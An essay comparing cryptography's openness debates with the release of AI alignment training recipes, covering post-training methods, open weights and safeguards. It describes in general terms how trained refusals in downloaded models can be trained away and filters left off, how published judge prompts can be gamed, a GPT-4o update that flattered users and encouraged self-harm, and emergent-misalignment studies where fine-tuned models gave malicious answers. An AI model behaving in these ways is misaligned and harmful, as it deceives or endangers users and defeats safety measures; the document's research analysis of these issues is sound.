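# Lessons from cryptography openness debates for releasing alignment training recipes

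## What was published in cryptography and what is published in alignment training

Cryptography is the study and practice of making messages readable only to their intended recipients. In the United States it was mainly a government subject until the 1970s, when university researchers and companies took it up and began to publish. For the next 25 years, officials, academics and companies argued over whether researchers could publish strong encryption in journals, whether companies could export it in products, and whether the public could use it without a built-in way for the government to read their messages.

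A similar argument now concerns large AI models. Developers train these models to behave in particular ways, including refusing to help with serious harm, and some publish how they do it. An *alignment training recipe* is the written principles, data, training code and settings that together produce a model's intended behaviour. People who publish recipes want others to check and improve them. Others worry that the same knowledge and tools help someone remove the safeguards. How far the cryptography dispute can guide this one depends first on what people released in each.

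### Ciphers, keys and the agencies that read messages

A cipher is a procedure that turns a readable message into apparent noise and back again. A key is secret information that the procedure takes as a second input, so two people using the same cipher with different keys get different results. An encryption procedure E takes a key K and a message M and gives a ciphertext C = E(K, M), and the matching decryption procedure D recovers the message as M = D(K, C).

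On a computer, the key is a string of ones and zeros. Its length limits the cipher's strength, because an eavesdropper can always try every key. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values. In the 1990s, US exporters could sell ciphers with 40-bit keys abroad without an individual licence. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for one personal computer to search in days. The Data Encryption Standard, the US government's civilian cipher of the 1970s, used 56-bit keys, which have about 65,000 times as many. The cipher's procedure doesn't need to be secret. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule in cryptography, a cipher should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is known.

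Ciphers of this kind require both parties to have the same key, which they must first exchange by courier or some other safe channel. A thousand people who all want to talk privately in pairs need 499,500 keys. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) proposed what is now known as public-key encryption. Each user has a public key to encipher messages and a private key to decipher them. Nobody can feasibly calculate the private key from the public one; the paper's example of an infeasible calculation was one of 10¹⁰⁰ instructions. Hellman explained two years later, in *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography*, that users can therefore print their public keys in a directory without revealing their private keys. Anyone can then send a user a message that only that user can read. The same mathematics can supply the equivalent of a written signature, which the holder of the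 private key makes and anyone with the public key can check.

Governments that read foreign messages had reason to dislike this. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the United States and protects the government's own. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), cryptography policy and information about cryptography were largely the agency's domain until the 1970s. A small commercial market existed, but the most advanced techniques were classified. Cheap computing then led banks to want encryption for wire transfers, businesses to see money in networked computers, and a handful of academic mathematicians and engineers to start serious research. *Regulating Contested Reality*, published by Technology's Stories, traces these changes through to the agency's attempts to gain authority over the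 field.

Diffie and Landau observed in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that police and intelligence organisations increasingly relied on electronic eavesdropping and expected commercial cryptography to deprive them of sources. Agencies that read foreign traffic depend on much of it being unencrypted or weakly encrypted, and a cheap, strong cipher protects a foreign ministry's cables as well as a bank's transfers.

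### How post-training works

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the two main phases in which developers set the weights. During pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous body of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but mostly just continues whatever text it receives. *Post-training* follows and shapes how the model behaves and much of what it can do.

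The Swiss model family Apertus is a good example because its developers at ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre published nearly every part of the process. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

Alignment training starts from written principles. Apertus has a published charter. In January 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released a longer document, a "constitution" that sets out the values it wants Claude to have, the reasons for them, and a few absolute prohibitions. Such a document changes a model only after someone turns it into training material. Anthropic has Claude do much of that work. Claude writes conversations in which the constitution matters, writes answers that follow it, and ranks possible answers, all of which can be used to train later versions.

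The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers pair prompts with good example answers and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. The Apertus mixture has 3.7 million examples, but only about 16,000 show a refusal or something like it. The team left most of the safety behaviour to later stages.

Those later stages replace the example answer with a signal about quality. For tasks with a checkable result, such as mathematics or programming, a program can run or verify the model's output and issue a reward. Where quality is a matter of judgement, developers collect preferences. For its fixed preference dataset, the Apertus team had 24 models answer the same prompts and a separate judge model score each answer from one to five for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The team then paired the best and worst answers to each prompt, which produced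 245,898 pairs.

A method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) turns such pairs into changes in the weights. Write p for the probability that the model now gives an answer and p₀ for the probability it gave before this stage. For a chosen answer a and a rejected answer b, training minimises

−log σ( β [ log(p(a)/p₀(a)) − log(p(b)/p₀(b)) ] )

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The constant β governs how strongly the method holds the model near its starting point. For the fixed dataset the Apertus team used a variant that also corrects for the length of the answers.

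The 8-billion-parameter model then went through a short final training stage based on the charter. The model answers a prompt, and a judge model reads the answer alongside the charter and writes advice on how to follow the charter more closely. The software then computes how probable each word of the answer would have been if the model had been given that advice. Training moves the model's probabilities without the advice towards those values. Xu and colleagues used 8,354 prompts and 117 updates, and the run took two hours on 128 chips.

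Every stage ends in a training run. The software takes a batch of examples, calculates which direction to move each weight to improve the score, moves every weight slightly, and repeats. The preference stage alone raised Apertus's charter-alignment scores by more than 20 points at both model sizes. It also raised mathematics scores by more than four points, so a recipe for good behaviour can also improve capability.

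Post-training usually costs less than pre-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 chips, with roughly 47 days for pre-training and nine for post-training. At $2 per chip-hour, the total training cost comes to $2.75 million.

### What a recipe contains

A complete alignment training recipe has these parts:

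- the written principles
- the prompts
- the example answers
- the preference pairs or reward checks, with the instructions for any judge model
- the training code
- the settings, such as the order of the stages, the size of each update and the number of updates

The last item can determine the result, even though it looks minor. The Apertus team left the charter stage out of its 70-billion-parameter model because the stage seemed to make the model worse at mathematics. After the release, the team traced the problem to a difference in how two runs configured the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model. With the mismatch fixed, the stage worked but added little.

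Few developers publish all of this. Xu and colleagues point out that even the strongest models with downloadable weights typically come without their data, code, recipes or values. The Apertus release includes everything on the list, plus copies of the model from successive stages. Ettinger and colleagues also released their training logs, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies another release with data mixtures, code and configurations for each stage. Anthropic has put its constitution in the public domain, which covers only the first item on the list. The Apertus team did withhold the criteria for its manual tests for dangerous uses, such as help with weapons, because the criteria could be useful to malicious people.

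### Four things a developer can release

A developer can release an idea in a paper, a full recipe with data and code, the weights of a finished model, or access to a running service. The four differ in what the recipient still has to supply and whether the developer can withdraw them.

| Release | What it lets the recipient do | What the recipient still needs | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
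| Idea in a paper | Understand the method and rebuild it | Data, code, settings, a base model, computing power | No |
| Full recipe with data and code | Repeat the training, or change it and repeat it | A base model, computing power | Not once others hold copies |
| Weights | Run and retrain the model in private | Computing power, and data for any retraining | Not once others hold copies |
| Access to a service | Send requests and receive answers | An account | Yes, except for answers that users have kept |

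Two OpenAI releases show the difference in the last column. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model it ran as a service. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it released the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which went on to be downloaded more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast the two cases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, noting that OpenAI has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies of gpt-oss-120b they already have.

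Models like gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone may download, are called *open-weight models*. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes irreversibility as a defining feature of such releases, since a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are out. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere.

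Even after a provider withdraws a service, other models trained on its answers can keep some of its abilities. This kind of training is called *distillation*, and some researchers have used it to pass on advanced abilities with as few as 1,000 examples. Some services also let customers fine-tune a model on the provider's machines, so customers can change its behaviour without receiving the weights.

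Cryptography also came as papers, programs, chips and services, but getting from one to another was easier. A programmer with the source code of an encryption program such as PGP, which appeared in 1991, could produce a working copy in minutes for almost nothing. Someone with the full Olmo 3 recipe but no base model would have to spend millions. The cost falls sharply for anyone who starts from released weights, because they pay only for post-training.

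### Three kinds of safeguard

A *safeguard* is anything that keeps a model from helping to cause harm. The word covers three quite different things, and releasing a model's weights affects each one differently.

*Trained refusals* sit in the weights. Post-training teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and further training can teach it to stop declining.

*Filters* are separate programs that check requests to the model and its answers, and block what they classify as dangerous. Users of a company's service have no access to these filters, but someone who runs downloaded weights just leaves them off.

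As a third safeguard, developers can remove documents on a dangerous subject from the pre-training data so that the model never learns it. A misuser then has to supply the missing knowledge, either through further training or by including it with the question. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model without knowledge of biological threats still answered questions about them when given a suitable text. They also find that filtering works better for limiting knowledge than for shaping behavior. Removing a whole scientific domain can leave a lasting gap in the model's knowledge, but removing toxic text or examples of compliance with harmful requests does not produce a model that stays well behaved.

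An alignment training recipe mainly covers how a model is trained to refuse requests. Developers put filters in the service around the model and remove dangerous knowledge mostly during pre-training, so they can publish the recipe without disclosing the details of either.

### When a rule is enforceable

Governments tried several kinds of control on cryptography and have several available for AI. Four questions help to tell which of them could work.

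1. Can the authority find the people it wants to regulate? A company that sells a service has an address and a bank account. People who download a file may be anonymous and live anywhere.
2. Can those people comply? OpenAI could restore an earlier GPT-4o. No developer could obey an order to recall weights that strangers have already copied.
3. Would anyone see a breach? A provider can monitor requests to its own service. Nobody monitors a person who retrains a downloaded model on a private machine.
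4. Is a substitute available out of reach? A ban on one product achieves little if people can get an equivalent from a country where the ban does not apply.

A rule is *enforceable* when the answer to the first three questions is yes and the answer to the fourth is no. Many rules fall in between. An order to a hosting site to remove a model does well on the first three questions and poorly on the fourth, but may still be worth having if the aim is to stop casual misuse.

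### Timeline of the two debates

- 1975: The US government proposes the Data Encryption Standard, with its 56-bit key, for civilian use.
- November 1976: Diffie and Hellman publish the idea of public-key encryption. New America, a US think tank, dates the debate over the public's right to use encryption from this discovery.
- July 1977: Hellman and Diffie are in what Hellman later called "a major fight" with the NSA over the standard, as he recounts in SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*.
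- 1991: The programmer Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spreads over the internet.
- 1993: The US government announces the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device with built-in access for the state. It gives up the effort by 1996.
- 1996: President Clinton moves commercial encryption from the list of controlled munitions to the list of controlled commercial goods.
- 14 January 2000: The Bureau of Export Administration issues looser export rules, which industry regards as a victory, according to Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*.
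- 2024: A US agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, finds that the evidence does not yet justify restricting open weights and recommends building the capacity to monitor them, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts.
- August 2025: OpenAI releases gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019.
- September 2025: The Apertus team releases its first models together with their charter, data pipelines and training code.
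- January 2026: Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution for anyone to use without permission.
- October 2026: The Apertus team publishes version 1.5, with the recipe and judge prompts for training a model on its charter.

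## Whether protection should depend on keeping the method secret

In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, was that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system", and cryptographers now routinely assume this. If AI safeguards could also work when attackers know the method, developers would lose little by publishing their alignment training recipes, and outsiders could help improve them.

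### The argument for open methods

The cryptographers' argument has three premises:

1. Methods leak. Every device that uses a cipher contains it, so anyone who buys, steals or captures a device can take it apart. Manufacturers and their staff have copies too.
2. Public attack finds flaws. Designers tend to overlook the same mistake each time they check their own work, while outsiders bring different ideas and can make a name for themselves by breaking something.
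3. A leaked key is easy to replace, but a leaked design is not. Two people can agree on a new key in minutes. To change the cipher they need new software or hardware, and so does everyone they talk to.

Designers should therefore put all the secrecy into the key, and make everything else strong enough to publish.

The argument against relying on secrecy doesn't oblige anyone to publish everything. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, since the attacker must first work out how it functions. They object to secrecy as the main defence because it gives false confidence and because designs tend to get worse when outsiders can't examine them.

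Bruce Schneier, a security specialist cited by Hall and colleagues, has noted that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the bugs promptly. Cryptographers have built institutions to make that happen. The US standards agency NIST runs multi-round competitions in which every candidate cipher must be described publicly, and the company RSA offered prizes for finding weaknesses in its system.

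### The Data Encryption Standard: a public cipher with private reasons

IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard around 1974, with technical advice from the NSA. The government published the whole algorithm and, in 1977, adopted it as a standard. Its core is a set of eight lookup tables, called S-boxes, that each turn six bits into four. IBM did not explain how it chose the tables' values, and many people suspected a hidden trapdoor.

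Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, eventually explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team had known about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful attack, since 1974 and had chosen the cipher's tables to resist it.

The attacker takes two messages, a and b, that differ in a known way, gets the target machine to encrypt both, and compares the results. Before each table lookup, the cipher mixes the message with key bits using an operation written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If k is the key, then

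(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

so the key cancels out, and the attacker can follow the difference between the messages without knowing it. The tables turn some input differences into particular output differences more often than others. By finding a likely pattern of differences through the cipher's 16 rounds, and enough pairs of messages that fit it, the attacker can work back to the key.

IBM's team limited those odds. For any input difference, at most eight of the 32 possible pairs of inputs could produce the same output difference, so no output difference had a probability above 1/4. A pattern that passes through n active tables therefore has a probability of at most about (1/4)ⁿ. The team also arranged the connections between rounds so that any pattern had to pass through many tables.

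The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began investigating the same attack in 1988 and later published it. They estimated that breaking the full cipher would require the target's own machine to encrypt about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ messages chosen by the attacker, or more than 1,000 terabytes. Coppersmith considers that infeasible. Biham and Shamir write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that he revealed IBM's earlier knowledge of the attack shortly before their book went to the publisher.

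So the cipher met Kerckhoffs's standard, because its strength didn't depend on keeping the design reasons secret. It held up when outsiders discovered the attack themselves. Coppersmith is defending his own work, but the amount of data that Biham and Shamir needed for their attack supports him.

IBM and the NSA withheld knowledge of how to attack ciphers in general. Coppersmith says that after discussions with the agency, the team decided that disclosure would weaken the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography. The secrecy lasted about 15 years. It fed the suspicion of a trapdoor, which IBM could not answer without revealing the attack. It also left other designers to build ciphers without knowing what they had to resist. Some of the earliest published work on the attack broke reduced or early versions of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT.

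An AI developer can likewise separate its method from what it knows about attacks. The Apertus team did something like this when it published its training recipe but withheld the criteria for its manual tests of dangerous uses.

### TETRA: a secret cipher with a short key

The Data Encryption Standard was public, so anyone could see that its key had only 56 bits, and Diffie and Hellman could argue that this was too few. Users of one of the TETRA radio ciphers could not examine it in this way because it was secret.

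TETRA is a European radio standard from the 1990s, used by police forces, emergency services, armies, and the operators of pipelines, railways and electricity networks. Most of the standard is public, but the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) kept the ciphers secret for more than two decades. Manufacturers could see them only after signing non-disclosure agreements, and had to protect their radios against reverse engineering.

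Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), in *All cops are broadcasting*, extracted three of the four main ciphers from an ordinary Motorola radio. They used software flaws to run their own code on it, then measured differences in running time to work out the key that protected the cipher module. One of the ciphers, TEA1, officially takes an 80-bit key, but its first step compresses the key to 32 bits, which leaves an attacker about 280 trillion times fewer keys to try. A single graphics card tried them all in 52 seconds. The attacker only has to listen, and can also decrypt old recordings.

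The case supports the premise that methods leak. After extracting the ciphers, Meijer and colleagues learned that researchers at Ruhr University Bochum already had TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source. The Bochum team had found the same weakness but did not plan to publish it. Intelligence agencies could presumably get copies too, so the secrecy was most effective at keeping the ciphers from people who might have warned users.

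The TEA1 case also supports the premise about replacement. No one can repair TEA1 without breaking compatibility with existing radios. An operator switching to another cipher must update or replace every device on the network, with no secure transition period. Meijer and colleagues expect this to be infeasible in many places.

The evidence on public attack is more mixed. Meijer and colleagues found no serious weakness in TEA2 or TEA3, apart from an oddity in one TEA3 table that they left for others to study. One of the worst flaws they did find was in how radios keep time. An attacker with a fake base station can make a radio encrypt two messages with the same stream of bits, then use what they know of one message to read the other. Anyone could have found this flaw from the published parts of the standard, but nobody reported it for over 20 years. Meijer and colleagues suspect that the secret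 ciphers put researchers off the whole system. That is plausible, since it was hard to test an attack without the ciphers, but the case also shows that a document can be public for a long time without anyone checking it properly.

In its July 2023 reply to the researchers, ETSI (2023) said that export rules determined the strength of the encryption, denied that this was a backdoor, and reported no known attacks on working networks. In the journalist Kim Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the committee responsible for TETRA, said that a full-strength TEA1 could not have been exported, that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier, and that users with greater needs should add a second layer of encryption. Governments had strongly recommended keeping the ciphers secret.

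Some of this is fair, since secrecy may well have delayed attackers with few resources. But the lack of known attacks is weak evidence when an eavesdropper leaves no trace, as Murgatroyd conceded when Zetter raised the point. His advice about a second layer also assumed that customers knew they needed one. ETSI told manufacturers about the shorter key, but customers could not look it up.

ETSI had already designed three replacement ciphers, and initially kept those secret too. In October 2023 its committee, including government representatives, agreed to publish the whole set. ETSI (2023) justified the decision with much the same argument cryptographers had made for decades, that public scrutiny lets people find and fix flaws before a cipher is in wide use.

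### What Hall, Mundahl and Park conclude about AI

Hall and colleagues draw three recommendations for AI from this history. Developers should say which failures their safeguards do not cover, as security engineers do in a "threat model". They should invite outsiders to look for flaws, and agree with them on how to report and publish what they find. And because most people can neither assess AI systems nor avoid them, the public needs institutions that can check the systems on its behalf.

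Most of this concerns finished systems, and a company could do all of it for a hosted model without publishing any training code. The obstacles that Hall and colleagues describe also mainly concern access to finished systems. Many AI services' terms of use prohibit or discourage the work needed to find vulnerabilities, and some developers have told researchers to redact their findings.

Two of their conclusions do concern training methods, and both point to differences from computer security. One is that a model's behaviour comes from its training data, whereas the design of ordinary software is separate from the private data it processes. A software company can therefore publish the design and protect the data. A training method published without its data is incomplete, but publishing the data may expose private information. This is probably less of a problem for alignment recipes than for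 pre-training, because developers can have models generate much of the data.

Disclosing the measures that training tries to improve can also make them unreliable, because people who know how they will be scored start to work for the score. In an alignment recipe, the measure might be the instructions to a judge model. Another developer could use them to train a model that scores well with the judge but behaves badly elsewhere. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research, where disclosure doesn't normally make a system worse at its job. They still see important benefits in disclosure, since nobody can properly understand a system without knowing what its developers trained it to do.

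Hall and colleagues find only "limited parallels" on misuse. The security community defended encrypted messaging and the anonymity network Tor because the features that help criminals also protect journalists and dissidents. Hall and colleagues think similar reasoning may apply to AI, depending on context. They also mention Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison, because flaws in AI models are similarly hard to fix. This difficulty is a serious problem for the analogy with ciphers. In computer security, people who find a flaw usually tell the developer privately, allow time for a repair, and then publish. If a repair cannot reach the copies already in use, the delay achieves much less.

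### What plays the part of the key

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. To apply the principle to an aligned model, we need to find something that the attacker still lacks after the developer publishes the recipe.

An attacker who knows exactly how a company trained a hosted model still lacks the weights and control of the company's servers. They can try to find wording that the model fails to refuse, and a published recipe might help them guess where the training has gaps. But the company can watch for such attempts, close accounts and correct the model. A hosted model can therefore come close to meeting Kerckhoffs's standard even if its recipe is fully public.

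Weights are still a poor substitute for a key. Someone whose key is stolen can easily replace it, which makes the old key useless for future messages. Training a new model can cost millions, and it doesn't stop thieves from using the old weights.

A person who downloads a model has the whole system, so the developer has no secret left that could act as a cryptographic key. Keeping the recipe private at most leaves that person with more to work out.

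| Protected thing | Who has to be stopped | What they lack | What helps after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted message | An eavesdropper | The key | A new key, for later messages |
| Hosted model | A customer seeking harmful help | The weights and control of the servers | A new model, though stolen weights still work |
| Film on a disc | The owner of the disc and player | Nothing, once they get the keys out of a player | Changes to later discs |
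| Downloaded model | The person running it | Nothing | Changes to later models |

### The DVD case

DVD copy protection, like a safeguard in a downloaded model, has to work on equipment controlled by the person it is meant to restrain. Film studios wanted customers to watch DVDs but not copy them. A player has to decrypt a film to show it, so every customer who owned a player also had what was needed to decrypt the film.

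*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit's judgment in the dispute, explains how the studios tried to manage this. In 1996 they obtained an encryption scheme, the Content Scramble System (CSS). It used a secret algorithm and a set of "player keys", which they licensed to manufacturers who promised to keep the keys confidential. The first films on DVD went on sale in 1997. In September 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, and two people he had met online reverse-engineered a licensed software player and extracted the keys and other information they needed. He seems to have wanted to play DVDs on Linux, an operating system that had no licensed player. The resulting program, DeCSS, saved an unprotected copy of a film to the user's hard drive.

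Within months, hundreds of websites had posted the program. The studios sent letters demanding its removal, with partial success, and then sued Eric Corley, who had posted it on the website of the hackers' magazine he published. They won an injunction, which the Second Circuit upheld. Free software for reading protected DVDs is still available, and one widely used library had a new release in July 2026.

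CSS had a secret design, a weak cipher and a 40-bit key, but the experience with its successor suggests that secrecy was not to blame for its failure. For high-definition discs, the industry adopted AACS, which had a published specification, a strong public cipher, 128-bit keys and a way to stop compromised players from opening new discs. In December 2006 an anonymous programmer released a tool that decrypted these discs for anyone who had obtained the keys. The cipher was sound, but the people the industry wanted to stop still had the discs and players, and publishing the method could not change that. Hall and colleagues note that secrecy remains common in copy protection, even though security researchers generally think poorly of it.

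Secrecy did gain the studios some time. Films were on sale for about two years before DeCSS appeared, and a public specification would have saved Johansen some work. A developer that releases a model's weights but withholds the recipe may gain time in the same way. How much depends on how far the recipe would help someone remove the model's refusals, which cannot be inferred from Kerckhoffs's principle or the history of DVDs.

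Trained refusals differ from DVD encryption in two relevant ways. Johansen needed keys from a licensed player, while a trained refusal has no key to extract. Also, a decrypted disc yields the complete film, but a model without refusals yields only what it has learned. If the developer removed documents on a dangerous subject before pre-training, removing the refusals exposes less about that subject. In both cases, though, one person who removes the protection can share the result with many others.

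### Who is protected from whom

Encryption protects the people who use it, so a bank will pay for a better cipher and install the repair when a researcher finds a flaw. A model's trained refusal to help with a weapon protects other people from the user. A user who wants the weapon benefits when the refusal fails and will not install an update that restores it.

The argument that public attacks improve security is weaker for downloadable models than for ciphers. Users can respond to a published flaw in a cipher because they learn of it along with the attackers. If someone publishes a way around a downloaded model's refusals, the developer can improve the next version, but the people who most need restraining can keep the old one.

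Officials in the cryptography dispute also worried about harm to third parties, since a cipher protects a criminal's messages as well as a bank's. They feared that the protection would work too well, whereas the fear with trained refusals is that it will fail. Criminals, like other users, wanted the protection a published cipher gave them. Other developers may want a published refusal recipe, but a hostile user mainly learns from it what to undo.

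Much of alignment protects users too. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o, those at risk included users whose self-harm it had encouraged. People also want a model that tells the truth, follows their instructions and admits when it is unsure. If a model reads email or web pages for them, they want it to ignore hostile instructions that a stranger has hidden in the text. In this case, the user controls the model and the attacker is an outsider, much as with a cipher. The attacker may know the recipe, and may even practise on a copy of the weights, so a sensible developer would build a defence that works anyway. The cryptographers' case for public testing applies here almost unchanged.

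The reply therefore covers recipes for honesty, following the user's instructions, avoiding flattery and resisting hidden instructions. It does not cover recipes for refusing to help with weapons, cyberattacks or abuse of other people. Self-harm falls in between, because someone in a crisis may try to remove a protection they would want at other times.

It also matters who runs the model. A hospital might download a model and offer it to patients through its website. The hospital holds the weights and has good reason to keep the refusals in place. Patients can only send questions, as with any hosted model. The hospital benefits from a public recipe that outsiders have tested.

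Published recipes usually mix these purposes. The Apertus recipe, for example, trains for qualities an ordinary user would want to keep, such as truthfulness, and for refusals a hostile user would want to remove. Cryptographers' case for openness is much stronger for truthfulness training than for refusal training, even when a developer releases both together.

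## What published recipes give alignment research

Cryptographers publish ciphers mainly so that strangers will try to break them. People who publish alignment training recipes want that too. They say publication also lets outsiders check whether a method works, repeat and improve it, and study how a behaviour arises during training. They add that developers that do little safety work of their own can adopt published methods.

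Released weights already provide some of this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists easier safety research as a benefit of open-weight models. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1, whose release let outside researchers do safety work on a system close to the best then available. But they conclude that a rigorous science of open-weight safety needs open research, methods and evaluations as well as weights.

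### Checking whether a method works

Casper and colleagues describe conflicting results on filtering pre-training data. Several teams found that removing documents about biological threats greatly reduced a model's knowledge of those threats. Another team found one version of this filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. Differences in method may explain the disagreement, but developers often don't report how much data they removed or how much computing power they used for filtering, so outsiders can't compare the methods properly.

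Unpublished training data can also mislead people who test training methods. *Reinforcement learning* trains a model to repeat the kinds of attempts at a task that earned a reward. Ettinger and colleagues, the Olmo 3 team, point out that if a model has already seen the test questions, meaningless rewards can raise its score as much as correct ones. A researcher could then credit the training with an improvement it did not cause. To rule this out, the team published all of the base model's training data, along with practice problems it had filtered to remove any overlap with that data.

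Commercial developers publish what they want their models to be like more readily than how they get there. Anthropic has its constitution, and OpenAI trains its models to follow a public document called the Model Spec, which lists desired traits. Outsiders can compare a model's conduct with these documents, but they can't test which part of the training produced it. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, built a public version of the missing step. Their method has three stages:

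1. Someone writes about ten first-person statements that describe a character, such as one that jokes gently or one that puts human flourishing first.
2. A "teacher" model plays the character and answers a set of prompts, while the model in training answers the same prompts normally. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then uses these pairs, with the teacher's answers as the preferred ones.
3. The partly trained model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and holds 2,000 conversations with itself. The team fine-tunes it on the results.

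The team trained 11 characters into each of three small open-weight models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. To test whether a character was more than an act, they told the models to stop role-playing and used a separate classifier to predict which character had written each answer. On average, the trained models stayed in character more reliably than models that were only instructed to play the part.

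Maiya and colleagues conclude that the training barely affects general ability, except for one deliberately harmful character. But in their results, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing character and to 47.4% with a loving one. Those drops are several times the reported margin of error, and an alignment recipe ought to protect truthfulness. The other two models showed no drop of that size.

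The team used GLM 4.5 Air both to write the preferred answers and to judge some of the results. They acknowledge that model judges may make the evaluation circular. Because the code and training data are public, anyone can repeat the work with another judge or look for the cause of Qwen's lower scores, which would not be possible with only a company's short description of its character training.

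### Repeating and improving it

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023. Until then, developers usually trained one model to predict people's preferences, then used reinforcement learning to make a second model score well with the first. DPO instead trains the model directly on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. The method fits in one formula, so other teams could adopt it from the paper alone. The Apertus, Olmo 3 and open character training teams all used it or a variant.

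The Allen Institute for AI released its first complete model in February 2024, and *OLMo* (2024) lists avoiding duplicated and costly work among the reasons. That November the institute released Tülu 3, a full post-training recipe for Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which included reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a further release that included training logs and thousands of copies of the model saved during training. Olmo 3 then extended the checkable tasks to programming and general chat and made the reinforcement learning four times as fast.

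Figures from Ettinger and colleagues give an idea of how much money a published setting can save. They say post-training theory is not developed enough to predict the best settings, so they have to try several. For supervised fine-tuning, they tried four update sizes, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. At their price of $2 per chip-hour, the search cost about $74,000, while a single run with the right value would have cost about $18,000. The saving is less certain for someone with a different base model, because the best settings vary between base models.

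Most of the improvement reported in the Olmo releases is in ability. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 0.9%, and Olmo 3.1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, scored 78.1%. The headline comparison covers mathematics, reasoning, coding, instruction following, knowledge and chat, but has no safety category. Better open post-training gives safety researchers more realistic models to work on, but it is at least as useful to people who just want a stronger model.

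### Studying how a behaviour arises

A finished model combines the effects of every training stage, but copies from each stage let researchers find out which one produced a behaviour. Maiya and colleagues used such copies to test whether their third stage, training on self-written material, had any effect. They had the original model answer a question in its usual helpful manner, then asked the trained model to continue. They measured how reliably a classifier recognised the intended character, with 1 meaning it always did. Llama scored 0.79 after the second stage and 0.95 after the third. Qwen rose from 0.66 to 0.86 and Gemma from 0.84 to 0.95.

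Olmo 3 allows this kind of study across all of training. Ettinger and colleagues released copies of the model from intermediate stages, and say researchers can trace its reasoning back to the training documents. They also released models that went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, so others can see how the base model's data affects the result.

One of the more important alignment findings of 2025 did not require a full training recipe. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious or disturbing answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called *emergent misalignment*. The effect disappeared when the training prompts gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a security class.

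Betley's team also saw the effect in an open-weight Qwen model. A few months later, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced it by training Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, including one with only 500 million weights, on bad medical, financial or sports advice. They could produce the effect with a very small change to the weights, which made it much easier to look for the cause inside the model.

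Developers need to know about this because a flaw in a narrow set of training examples could affect a model's conduct everywhere. But the researchers learned it from open weights and their own published datasets, without needing Meta's or Alibaba's alignment recipe. The full recipe matters more for explaining where the original good behaviour came from and why some models lose it more easily than others.

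### Publishing alignment and withholding capability

If openness speeds up both safety and raw ability, a developer might try to publish only its safety work. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, recommends this to governments. In its example, the United States discovers a better way to detect deceptive answers, or to keep a model's goals stable during training. If the government keeps the method secret, rival states keep building less safe systems, and an accident with one could harm everyone. If it publishes the method, the rivals' systems become safer and the United States keeps its lead, because alignment methods don't help anyone train a more powerful model.

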